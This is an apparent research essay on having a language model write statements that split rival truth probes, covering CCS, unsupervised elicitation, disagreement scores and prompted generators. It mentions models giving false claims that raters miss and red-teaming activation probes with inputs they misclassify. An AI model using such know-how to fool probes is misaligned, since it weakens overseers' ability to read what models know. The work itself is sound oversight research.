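# Using language models to write statements on which rival truth probes disagree

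## Candidate truth probes and why statements that split them are wanted

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and outputs the probability that a statement is true. Researchers build truth probes because a model's text is a poor guide to the information inside it. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to get high ratings from people may produce false claims that the raters cannot catch. Some methods train probes without true-or-false labels, so in principle they could work on questions that no human can answer. But these methods can produce several probes that agree on everyday statements while tracking different things, and they don't show the researcher which probe to keep.

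A researcher choosing between candidate truth probes can look for statements on which the probes give opposite answers, reliably determine whether a few of them are true, and drop the probes that were wrong. Existing collections contain few such statements, so the idea is to have another language model write them.

The *probed model* is the language model whose activations the probes read. The *candidate probes* are the few truth probes still under consideration, at most one of which may track what the researcher wants. A *split statement* is one that one candidate probe classifies as true and another as false. The *generator* is the language model that writes statements meant to split the candidates. A *trusted label* is a true-or-false judgment from a source reliable enough to decide between the candidates.

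### How a probe learns without labels

A language model turns each word or word fragment of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. To probe a statement, a researcher usually runs it through the model and copies the activations for the last word fragment at one chosen layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the output depends only on how far the statement's activations lie along that direction. When the statements are labeled true or false, choosing the weights is ordinary logistic regression.

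Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a way to choose them without labels, which they called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For the question "Is Paris in France?", CCS forms one text that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No", and collects the model's activations on both. It then subtracts from each activation the average over all texts with the same ending, because otherwise the easiest difference for a probe to find would be the final word. The probe assigns a probability p⁺ to the "Yes" text and p⁻ to the "No" text. Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

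[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. It would be useless alone, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything satisfies it perfectly. The right-hand term is the confidence term, which is small only when one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The consistency term is zero both for a probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 and for one that outputs 0.5 and 0.5, but the confidence term is 0.01 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

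Neither term settles which end of the scale means "true". A probe that outputs 0.1 for the "Yes" text and 0.9 for the "No" text pays the same 0.01. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups and leaves open which group is the true one. In their tests Burns and colleagues took whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, and they sketched a label-free way of fixing the sign by means of conjunctions. (Taking the better of two readings can never score below chance, which flatters the method a little.)

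Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for asking the models directly with a correction for their lean toward one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct asking and the trained probe. When prompts opened with wrongly answered questions, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy on the same model barely changed, from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS had therefore found something in the activations other than the model's next answer.

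### Why rival probes fit equally well

Suppose training has produced probe A, which tracks truth, and probe B, which tracks what most people believe. Both give a high probability to "Paris is in France". They disagree on "Lightning never strikes the same place twice", which is false (lightning strikes tall buildings repeatedly) but which we assume most people believe. Probe A gives this statement a probability of 0.05 and its negation 0.95, and probe B gives the reverse.

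With those numbers, both probes have the same CCS loss, with a consistency term of zero and a confidence term of 0.0025. Common belief follows the negation rule as well as truth does, because people who accept a saying reject its denial. Adding more pairs won't help distinguish the probes if both have the same loss on every pair.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved the general version in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any rule that sorts questions into two bins, some probe reproduces the rule and achieves the best possible CCS loss. It outputs 1 and 0 on the pair when the question falls in one bin, and 0 and 1 when it falls in the other. Using a slightly corrected, symmetrical form of the loss, they also showed that reversing any existing probe's answers on any chosen set of questions leaves the loss unchanged. These proofs establish only that such probes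 exist. A linear probe cannot express every rule, and training may never reach most of these probes. Which probe emerges depends on the prompt, the optimiser and whatever stands out in the activations, and no theorem guarantees that it will track truth.

Farquhar and colleagues showed, in experiments on models that are now several generations old, that probes can pick up a prominent feature of the text instead of the intended one. In one experiment, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and trained probes on the sentiment of the reviews. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and a substantial number of the CCS probes sorted the reviews by the added word with 100% accuracy. In another, each review came with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues cautioned that the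 probes in this second experiment might have tracked only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

Their subtler experiment most closely resembles the case of probes A and B. The task was to name the topic of a text. The prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, where she answered wrongly because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers then trained many CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. On company texts, almost half of the probes predicted Alice's wrong answer and others predicted the real topic, while on the remaining topics the probes did well. The same dataset and loss therefore produced two groups of probes that agree nearly everywhere but give opposite answers on one kind of text, a difference that tests on only animals and films would have missed.

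### Political leaning on the LIAR data

Label-free methods have improved since. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) presented an algorithm that looks for a logically consistent set of labels that the model can predict from one another. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, it was competitive with training on human labels. This seems like good news for anyone worried about probe B.

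The most direct reason for continued worry is a February 2026 study. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that the usual benchmarks are too kind, and built datasets with three features that real tasks are likely to have:

- Some property other than truth stands out more to the model. They added distracting features to solutions of school mathematics problems, and used two datasets of real comments in which two properties compete.
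- The training examples are mostly of one kind. Here they varied the share of correct mathematics solutions, and the share of safe computer commands in a set that also held malicious ones.
- Some items have no answer the model could know. They mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, on which a good method should stay near the middle of the scale.

No technique did reliably well on any of the three. The most relevant result for rival probes comes from LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Every method followed political stance when the prompt asked for it, and all except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the political labels better than the factual ones when the prompt asked for factual correctness. These ensembles combine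 many directions along which the activations on "Yes" and "No" texts differ most.

Stronger distractions seemed to do more harm. In the mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues take this to mean that label-free methods pick up whatever is most prominent to the model, almost regardless of what the prompt requests. The LIAR experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and factual correctness may well be more prominent in a current frontier model. That is a guess, and guessing is risky here because, as Canavan and colleagues stress, people want label-free methods for tasks where they have no labels to check against. A probe that follows political leaning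 could therefore go unnoticed until it does damage.

They also tested a remedy that starts from the same premise as split statements. If the most prominent property is the wrong one, a label-free method might still find several prominent properties, including the right one. They pooled the resulting predictors into an ensemble, which helped in some cases but not reliably. When most of the predictors are wrong, they outvote those that are right. Split statements would instead show where the predictors disagree, so that researchers could collect labels there.

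### How many candidates would remain

All this helps only if there are few enough candidates to list. Burns (2022) gives a reason to expect that there are in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, an essay written to accompany the CCS paper. He argued that it would be useful for a future model that knows more than any human to represent whether a statement is true and whether a human would think it true. Routinely representing whether a particular celebrity would think so would be of little use. There should therefore be only a few "truth-like" features, and a method like CCS could find them one at a time by requiring each new probe to be uncorrelated with those already found.

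The remaining uncertainty can then be counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Two candidates leave one bit of uncertainty, eight leave three, and 1,024 leave ten. Burns usually imagined between one and three bits, and thought that even ten would not make much difference.

Burns's own way of supplying the missing bits, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes, needed no labels. He proposed testing the probes on questions so hard that humans have no opinion. The probe that tracks human belief should stay near 50/50, while the probe that tracks the model's own verdict should be confident one way or the other. This requires probes to be unsure where there is nothing to be sure about, but Canavan and colleagues found that the methods they tested were about as confident on political value judgements as on mathematics. A value judgement is not the same as a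 hard factual question, so this finding counts against the test but doesn't refute it. The test also doesn't cover the lightning case, where human belief is confident and wrong. A trusted label for that statement is easy to get and separates the probes immediately.

Farquhar and colleagues disputed Burns's view that there are few truth-like features. They argued that representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, as well as superstitions, would help a model predict internet text. A reader of the essay replied with a hypothetical case in which each fact has its own coordinate in the activations, positive when a text asserts the fact and negative when a text denies it. Any pattern of plus and minus signs over the coordinates would then define a perfectly consistent probe, and d coordinates allow 2ᵈ such patterns. The reader thought this exact encoding unlikely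 but expected real models to encode clusters of facts, such as those one party accepts and another rejects, which would still leave a great many combinations.

Split statements can narrow down a large set of candidates with few labels. Labelling a statement that divides the candidates evenly removes half of them, so a million candidates would ideally need only about twenty labels. Real statements rarely divide them so evenly, so the actual number would be higher. The approach fails if there are too many candidates to list, or if none of them tracks truth. The second possibility is a serious one. Burns guessed that the language models of 2022 might represent only something like "what a human would say is true", and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that common linear classifiers fail to capture reliable directions for truth. If every candidate is some sort of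 probe B, trusted labels can expose them all but cannot produce a probe A.

### Why ordinary datasets rarely split the candidates

Datasets for truth probes consist mostly of simple factual statements. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of AI users affect models' trust and cooperation, is typical. It trained its truth probe on four sets of 354 statements each: facts about cities, Spanish–English translations, and a negated version of each. On 200 held-out statements in each of 15 models, the probe reached an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. A probe for common belief would probably score about as well, because few statements about cities or translations have a popular wrong answer. Researchers also reuse each other's material. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) takes its factual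 statements from a collection drawn from two older ones, and adds negations and combinations using "and" and "or".

If only one statement in 500 splits a pair of probes, a random sample of 100 will contain no such statement about four times out of five. Labeling those 100 statements then won't help choose between the probes.

Sometimes a researcher can write split statements by rule, for example by adding "not" to affirmative sentences. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) builds on the finding that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They fail because activations contain one direction that follows truth whether or not the sentence is negated, and another that follows truth in affirmative sentences and reverses in negated ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in an early layer, the reversing direction accounted for about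 38% of the truth-related variance and the general one for about 10%. A researcher could not tell the two directions apart on affirmative sentences, but they give opposite answers on every negated sentence.

That worked because someone already suspected that negation was the difference. Likewise, anyone who knows that probe B tracks common belief can compare it with probe A on a list of misconceptions, such as TruthfulQA. The harder and more usual case is a researcher who has two probes with high scores and no idea what separates them, and who has only the probes' outputs to go on. A generator can write statements on many subjects, the probes can score each one, and the gap between their outputs can serve as a disagreement score for ranking the statements or for training the generator to write more like the best of them. Not every split will be informative. *The Trilemma of Truth* sets apart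 statements that are neither true nor false as far as the model's knowledge goes, and two probes may differ on those only because of noise.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a language model writes statements to split rival truth probes. The closest study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), tests whether a model that plays a historical figure also comes to represent that figure's errors as true. For each of 15 personas, Claude wrote 120 false statements that the persona would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on matching topics that the persona would have rejected. A newer version of Claude helped audit the statements.

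Within Llama 3.3 70B, the direction that separates accepted falsehoods from rejected ones was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (0 means no overlap, 1 means the same direction). So a model can represent "people of that time believed this" separately from truth, which is roughly what probes A and B require. However, Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes with labels and chose the contrast between truth and period belief in advance. They also acknowledge that their truth probe may track coherence or the likelihood of a text, in which case it too would need to be tested as a candidate.

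The existing methods most similar to the generator are red teaming and a branch of active learning. In red teaming, one language model writes prompts meant to make another misbehave, and this work has shown how both prompted and trained generators behave and how they go wrong. In the relevant branch of active learning, several classifiers vote, and their disagreements determine which examples a person should label. This work provides ways to measure disagreement and use labels efficiently. Neither method involves probes that read activations, so experiments are still needed to test whether their lessons hold for rival truth probes.

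## Scoring a statement by how far the probes disagree

The simplest disagreement score for two probes with outputs p₁ and p₂ is the absolute difference, |p₁ − p₂|. It is 0 when the outputs are equal and 1 when one probe outputs 1 and the other outputs 0.

A wide gap between the probes' outputs doesn't guarantee a split statement. Outputs of 0.95 and 0.55 are 0.40 apart, but both probes classify the statement as true. A researcher who wants split statements can also require the outputs to fall on opposite sides of 0.5. That requirement is too weak on its own, because outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 meet it.

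### The expected information from one label

A score from information theory takes confidence into account and works for any number of probes. It uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. For a probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.9, and zero at 0 or 1. For K probes with outputs p₁ to p_K and average output p̄, the score is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

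h(p̄) − [h(p₁) + … + h(p_K)] / K

A statement's score is high when the probes' average output is close to 0.5 but each probe's output is close to 0 or 1. If two probes both output 0.5, the score is zero, because they are equally uncertain.

The formula gives the information that a researcher can expect from one trusted label. To see why, treat each probe as a hypothesis: if probe k is the right one, the statement is true with probability p_k. Before any labels arrive, each of the K hypotheses has the same weight, 1/K. Two things are unknown, namely which probe is right and what the label will be. Their combined uncertainty is the same whichever of them the researcher learns first:

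uncertainty about the probe + uncertainty about the label once the probe is known = uncertainty about the label + uncertainty about the probe once the label is known

Moving one term to each side gives

uncertainty about the probe − uncertainty about the probe once the label is known = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty about the label once the probe is known

The left side is the expected information from the label. On the right, h(p̄) is the uncertainty about the label for a researcher who doesn't know which probe to believe, and who should therefore give the statement the average probability, p̄. The other term is the average of h(p_k) over equally weighted probes, where h(p_k) is the uncertainty that remains if probe k is known to be right.

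Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues used this rearrangement in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) to choose which examples to label, and named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). The right side is more practical to compute because it needs only the predictions, while the left side requires new weights for every statement and every possible label. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) traces the quantity to Dennis Lindley's 1956 work on the information that an experiment provides, and *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) points out that several fields use the same quantity under different names.

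With more than two probes, the score also depends on how evenly they split. Four probes that output 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 score 0.71 bits. If three output 0.95 and one outputs 0.05, the largest gap between probes is still 0.90, but the score falls to 0.56 bits because the label will probably rule out only one probe.

### Three statements

Suppose probes A and B give these made-up outputs:

| Statement | Probe A | Probe B | Gap | Opposite sides of one half | Expected information |
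|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 | No | 0.003 bits |
| In botany, a banana is a berry | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.46 bits |
| Ljubljana has more than 40 bridges | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.03 bits |

For the banana statement, the probes' average output is 0.525, which has an entropy of 0.998 bits. The entropies of the two individual outputs are 0.469 and 0.610 bits, which average 0.539. The difference between 0.998 and 0.539 is 0.46 bits, almost half of the one bit needed to decide between two probes.

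The bridge statement meets the definition of a split statement, but labeling it barely helps a researcher choose between the probes. Both probes give it a probability near 0.5, so neither does much worse than the other whatever the label is. If the statement is true, the weight on probe A rises only from 0.50 to 0.60. A true label on the banana statement raises it to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.15), or 0.86. To reach 0.86 with statements like the bridge one, a researcher would need five true labels in a row, and even if probe A is right, four in ten such statements would be false.

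The statement with outputs 0.95 and 0.55 doesn't split the probes, but its expected information is 0.17 bits, almost six times that of the bridge statement. If the statement were labeled false, the label would count heavily against the probe that output 0.95. Expected information is therefore the better guide for choosing which statements to label, and the split requirement is mainly useful for finding cases that a person can easily interpret.

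Weak disagreements like the bridge statement may be common. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, with those of probes trained on the same models' activations. Most disagreements occurred when the probe or the model was uncertain. On two of the three question sets, the probe and the model rarely gave confident, opposite answers. A raw split rate would have counted the weak disagreements the same as the confident ones.

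A result from the same study is a problem for the derivation, which assumes that one probe is right everywhere. On science questions, GPT-J's own answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's were 88.6%, but a weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. Each was better on some questions. If two truth probes behave like that, the labels on split statements will favor one probe on some and the other on the rest, and the right conclusion may be that neither should be chosen outright.

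### Calibration and sign

The information formula treats each probe's output as a probability. This is reasonable only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the statements it scores at 0.7 are true. Many probes aren't calibrated, and some don't even produce probabilities. For example, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* includes support vector machines, which output a distance from a dividing boundary, so it fits a separate curve to turn those distances into probabilities.

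Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested the calibration of probes on four small language models, using medical questions in four writing styles, from textbook prose to clinical shorthand. To measure calibration error, they sorted the probes' outputs into ten bins, compared the average output in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averaged the differences. An error below 0.05 usually counts as good, but the average across the 16 combinations of model and style was 0.341. The probes still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.775 on textbook prose. For one model, however, the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect answers ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. For such a probe, it would make little sense to define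 disagreement as two outputs falling on opposite sides of 0.5.

Poor calibration can make probes appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two probes use the same direction in the activations, but one has weights five times as large. When the probe with the smaller weights outputs 0.60, the other outputs 0.88. This gap of 0.28 is larger than the gap for the bridge statement, even though the two probes rank all statements in the same order.

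An overconfident probe can also dominate the score and distort the updating. Suppose probe A always stays between 0.40 and 0.60, while probe B always outputs 0.01 or 0.99. The gap is then at least 0.39 on every statement. Outputs of 0.55 and 0.99 score 0.24 bits, eight times as much as the bridge statement, although both probes classify the statement as true. If that statement turns out to be false, updating on that one label favors probe A by 45 to 1, even if probe B is better at telling true statements from false ones.

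Researchers can put the probes on a common scale in at least two ways. One is Platt scaling, which uses labeled examples to fit an S-shaped curve that converts raw outputs to probabilities. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, it cut the average error to 0.135, but the error stayed above 0.05 for 15 of the 16 combinations. The examples can be ordinary statements, which are easy to label, but a curve that fits those may not fit the strange statements that a generator writes.

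The other way, which needs no labels, is to run every probe on the same reference collection and replace each output with its rank, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. This removes any difference in scale, including the fivefold difference above. But ranks aren't probabilities, so the entropy formula no longer gives a result in bits. A probe whose outputs are all noise between 0.49 and 0.51 also gets ranks spread from 0 to 1, which makes it look as decisive as any other. And a rank of one half marks the border between true and false only if about half of the reference statements are true.

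Sign errors, which CCS is prone to, are a more basic problem. If two copies of one probe have opposite signs, a statement that gets 0.95 from one gets 0.05 from the other, for a score of 0.71 bits. Any statement with an output near 0 or 1 then gets a high score, so a search for disagreement would return ordinary facts. The fix is to check each probe against a few statements whose truth nobody disputes and flip any probe that gets them backwards.

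A probe can also reverse on only some statements, and flipping its sign for all of them would not fix that. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, set up a game in which a model should report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials could be tracking either. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, one had an AUC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other had 0.080, so the second ranked them almost entirely in reverse. The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. A researcher can tell a partial reversal from a sign error by checking ordinary statements, because a sign error reverses those too.

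### Query by committee

The idea of labeling the examples on which classifiers disagree goes back at least to *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), which proposed training an even-numbered committee of learners on the same examples. The algorithm looks for an input that half of the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, and asks a teacher for the right answer. With a large enough committee, each answer eliminates about half of the rules still consistent with the data, and so provides about one bit of information.

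A simple example is a guessing game with a hidden number between 0 and 1. The learner names a point, and the teacher replies whether the hidden number is higher or lower. If the learner picks points at random, most of them soon fall outside the interval that still contains the number and add no information, so the error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of queries. Always picking the midpoint of that interval halves it with each query, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold.

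In the version that Seung and colleagues simulated, the committee screens random inputs until its members disagree on one. They noted that as the learners improve, disagreements become rarer and the search takes longer, so algorithms that construct queries directly may be better. With rival truth probes, disagreements are rare and the search is slow from the start.

A learner that constructs its own queries can gain information from every one and still stop improving. In *Information, prediction, and query by committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues described two guessing games played at once, each with its own hidden number. A learner that asks about only one number can gain a full bit from every query but never learn the other, so its overall error stops falling. They attributed this to the fact that constructed queries may have little to do with the inputs on which the learner will be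 tested. They preferred to select queries from a random stream of inputs, and proved that for a broad class of problems this makes the error fall exponentially with the number of queries. Their proof assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that one of the available rules is exactly right, and neither assumption is safe for truth probes.

The score should be recomputed after every label. Ten statements about fruits that people don't realize are berries might each score 0.46 bits, but together they cannot provide 4.6 bits, because finding out which of two probes is right provides at most one bit. With eight candidates, those ten labels might settle which probes follow common belief without distinguishing among the rest. The average in the formula should weight the probes equally only for the first label, and after that should give more weight to those that have predicted the labels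 well.

The original committee rule counts votes and ignores confidence. Houlsby and colleagues compared it with their entropy-based score and found that it was often only slightly worse on real datasets. It did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points near the class boundary. Like the bridge statement, these points divide the votes evenly, but their labels provide little information.

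### Controversial sentence pairs

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) provides probably the best evidence that searching for disagreement can separate language-based classifiers. It compared nine language models to find which best matched people's sense of how likely a sentence is to occur. Two of the models counted two-word or three-word sequences, two were recurrent networks (an RNN and an LSTM), and five were transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2). All nine are now old, but that doesn't affect the comparison between ways of choosing sentences.

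The researchers recruited 100 native English speakers in ten groups of ten and gave each group a different set of sentence pairs. Participants read each pair of eight-word sentences, chose the one they would be more likely to encounter, and rated their confidence. A model predicted a choice correctly if it gave the chosen sentence the higher probability. To estimate how well any model could do, the researchers also predicted each participant's choices from the majority vote of the other nine in the group. They replaced 21 participants who too often preferred scrambled sentences to normal ones.

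The experiment began with 90 pairs of sentences drawn at random from Reddit. On average, any two models preferred the same sentence in 84.5% of these pairs, and no two of the nine differed significantly in accuracy. Even the model that counted two-word sequences did quite well. Very different models looked interchangeable on random sentences, much as truth probes do on facts about cities.

Next, they searched 231,725 Reddit sentences for controversial pairs. They converted each model's probabilities to ranks to remove differences in calibration. For every two models, they looked for pairs in which one model ranked the first sentence very low and the second in its upper half, while the other model did the reverse. An optimization program picked 360 pairs, ten for each of the 36 combinations of models. One pair was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when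 you need him". GPT-2 ranked the question about Roche higher. ELECTRA ranked the sentence about rust higher, and all ten participants preferred it too.

Only the choice of sentences had changed, but on these pairs the models differed in how well they predicted human choices. GPT-2 did significantly better than every other model except RoBERTa, and six of the nine models fell significantly below the level set by the other participants' votes.

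The researchers also synthesized sentences. Starting from a natural one, a program replaced one word at a time from a list of 29,157, choosing the replacement that most reduced the sentence's probability under one model without pushing its probability under the other below that of the original. It stopped after eight failed attempts in a row, then started again from the same sentence with the models' roles reversed. The researchers scored each result by adding up the two reductions in log probability:

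log [p₁(n) / p₁(s₁)] + log [p₂(n) / p₂(s₂)]

Here n is the natural sentence, s₁ is the version written to look unlikely to model 1, and s₂ is the version written to look unlikely to model 2. For each combination of models, the ten attempts with the highest total score were kept out of 100, provided that the starting sentences covered the whole range from unlikely to likely.

Synthesized pairs separated the models more sharply than selected pairs did. GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA each scored significantly better than all six other models. The RNN and both counting models scored far below 50%, meaning people usually agreed with the rival model. Every model except GPT-2 scored significantly below the level set by the other participants. Because the two targeted models always disagree on a synthesized pair, each human choice agrees with only one of them, so a model's accuracy is relative to the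 particular rivals it faced.

When participants chose between a natural sentence and a version rewritten from it, they systematically preferred the natural one, even where a strong model rated the rewritten version at least as likely. People chose the rewritten sentence in only 22 of 100 cases when GPT-2 accepted it and the two-word counter rejected it. So even GPT-2, the best of the nine models, misjudged some sentences. Likewise, the truth probe that does best among the candidates may still be a poor guide to truth.

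A smaller follow-up resembles the case of rival probes even more closely, because it compared two ways of reading the same network. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA don't directly give the probability of a whole sentence, so researchers estimate it with different formulas. On random pairs of ordinary sentences, a popular shortcut formula predicted human choices as well as or slightly better than the formula Golan and colleagues had developed. They then synthesized 40 pairs for each network on which the two formulas disagreed, and showed them to 30 new participants. On these pairs, their own formula did far better. The shortcut strongly favored strings of long, rare words such as "Stravinsky cupboard nanny contented burglar babysitting unsupervised bathtub", a flaw that the random pairs had not revealed.

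It is uncertain how far these results carry over to truth probes. Golan and colleagues compared estimates of how likely a sentence is, not whether it is true, and their program swapped words instead of having a language model write whole statements. Their participants could also judge nonsense, by rating it unlikely, but nobody can check a truth probe's verdict on "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope", one of the sentences GPT-2 got wrong. Some of the extra separation from synthesized sentences may come from such nonsense, which would be useless for choosing between truth probes. The selected natural pairs avoid that problem, but nine or more of the ten participants agreed on only 36.6% of them, compared with 52.2% of the random pairs. People may also disagree more about sentences on which models disagree, which would make trusted labels harder to get.

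### What a score cannot detect

A score depends only on the probes' outputs, so it cannot be used to separate useful disagreements from meaningless ones. "The bank was steep" may split two probes because one responds to the slope of a riverbank and the other to the prices a bank charges. "Chocolate tastes better than vanilla" may split them even though no fact settles the matter. *The Trilemma of Truth* classes some statements as neither true nor false, but a score built from only those two answers cannot represent this third class. A separate judge has to remove such statements before anyone pays for labels, and training a generator with the score as its reward will encourage it to write more of them.

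Disagreement scores are especially likely to be misleading on unfamiliar text. When Mishra and colleagues tested probes trained on one set of medical exam questions on another set, the average AUC fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60, which is close to chance. Two probes that guessed independently with even odds would disagree on about half of all statements, and if their guesses were confident, those statements would top a ranking by disagreement. Discarding text that looks unusual is not a reliable fix, because probes can still work on such text. Questions written by real patients differed more from the training material than the second exam did on every surface measure, yet for the two larger models the probes worked about as well on them as on artificial patient questions.

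Wording alone can also make probes disagree. Rewriting the same medical facts in other styles lowered the average AUC by about 0.10, with the largest drop for clinical shorthand, and the probes tended to reject correct sentences that contained an explicit negation. If one probe handles negation and the other doesn't, they may disagree on "A banana is not a vegetable" without showing whether either one tracks common belief instead of truth. Failing on negation is still a reason to distrust a probe, but it isn't the reason the researcher was looking for.

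Paraphrasing can partly test whether the probes disagree about a statement's content or only its phrasing. A researcher can have a language model restate each high-scoring statement several times, in plain and formal language and with and without negation, and then average each probe's outputs after reversing those for the negated versions. If probe A stays near 0.90 and probe B near 0.15 across all the versions, their disagreement is probably about the content. If the gap disappears when "is not" becomes "fails to be", the disagreement was about the phrasing. The test requires a few more runs of the probed model but no trusted labels. It will not catch a statement that is vague in every version.

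## Generators that are only prompted

The simplest generator is an existing language model with a suitable prompt. Its weights never change, so any improvement has to come from the prompt.

### The prompting loop

A prompt can improve from round to round if the scores go back into it. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, described the general method. The prompt lists earlier outputs with their scores, the model writes new ones, and a program scores those and adds them to the list. They used it mainly to search for better prompts for other models. For split statements, one round would go as follows:

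1. The researcher writes a prompt that gives the task and a seed, such as a topic, and asks for short statements that are clearly true or false.
2. The generator writes a batch.
3. A judge removes statements that are vague or impossible to check.
4. A program runs the remaining statements through the probed model and the probes, and computes their disagreement scores.
5. The program adds the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring statements to the prompt, with their scores, and the generator writes the next batch.

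The generator cannot identify which features of the best statements raised their scores unless it also has the lowest-scoring ones for comparison.

Suppose the topic is food, each batch has only three statements, and the judge has not yet run. As before, probe A tracks truth, probe B tracks common belief, and the outputs are made up:

| Batch | Statement | Probe A | Probe B | Expected information |
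|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bees make honey | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | Rice grows underground | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.007 bits |
| 1 | Searing meat seals in its juices | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 bits |
| 2 | Sugar makes children hyperactive | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | Swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.37 bits |
| 2 | Fresh vegetables are better than frozen ones | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.25 bits |

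After the first batch, the generator has one high score to learn from. The probes might differ on meat, on the chemistry of cooking, or on kitchen lore. The second batch follows the kitchen lore guess, and all three statements score well. But the one about vegetables is too vague to label, since "better" could mean tastier, cheaper or more nutritious. If that statement went back into the prompt as a success, the third batch would probably contain more like it. The judge therefore has to run before both the feedback and the labeling.

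*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest measurement of what feedback adds when a model is prompted to write difficult exam questions. GPT-4 proposed topics, wrote questions from Wikipedia articles about them, and tested another model on the questions. Each topic and the tested model's accuracy on it were then added to the prompt, for eight rounds of five topics. Without this feedback, GPT-4 tended to propose well-known topics that were too easy. In history, even the best of the tested models got 44.0% of the final questions wrong with feedback, compared with 25.7% without it. In science, the figures were 47.5% and 14.4%. A run cost about $15.

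However, the spread between the models' accuracies, which is closer to what a search for split statements needs, hardly changed. For history, the average distance from the mean accuracy rose only from 3.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The loop had returned only accuracy, because measuring the spread would have required running every model in every round. With truth probes, one run of the probed model provides the activations for all the probes, so the loop can return their disagreement.

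Blandfort and Graham (2025) found in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* that feedback made a prompted model better at writing inputs that an activation probe misclassifies.

Instead of scoring the statements, one could prompt the generator to pick those that will split the probes best. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested the equivalent shortcut in the game of 20 Questions, where a player identifies something by asking yes-or-no questions. When GPT-4o chose the most promising question from a list, it identified 50% of the celebrities. The success rate was 86% when a program computed the expected information of each question, using the same kind of formula as for probes. It was 64% with only the first half of the formula, which ignores how uncertain the answer would be under each hypothesis. A newer model might choose better than GPT-4o did, but scoring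 statements with probes takes so little compute that there is little reason to rely on the model's choice.

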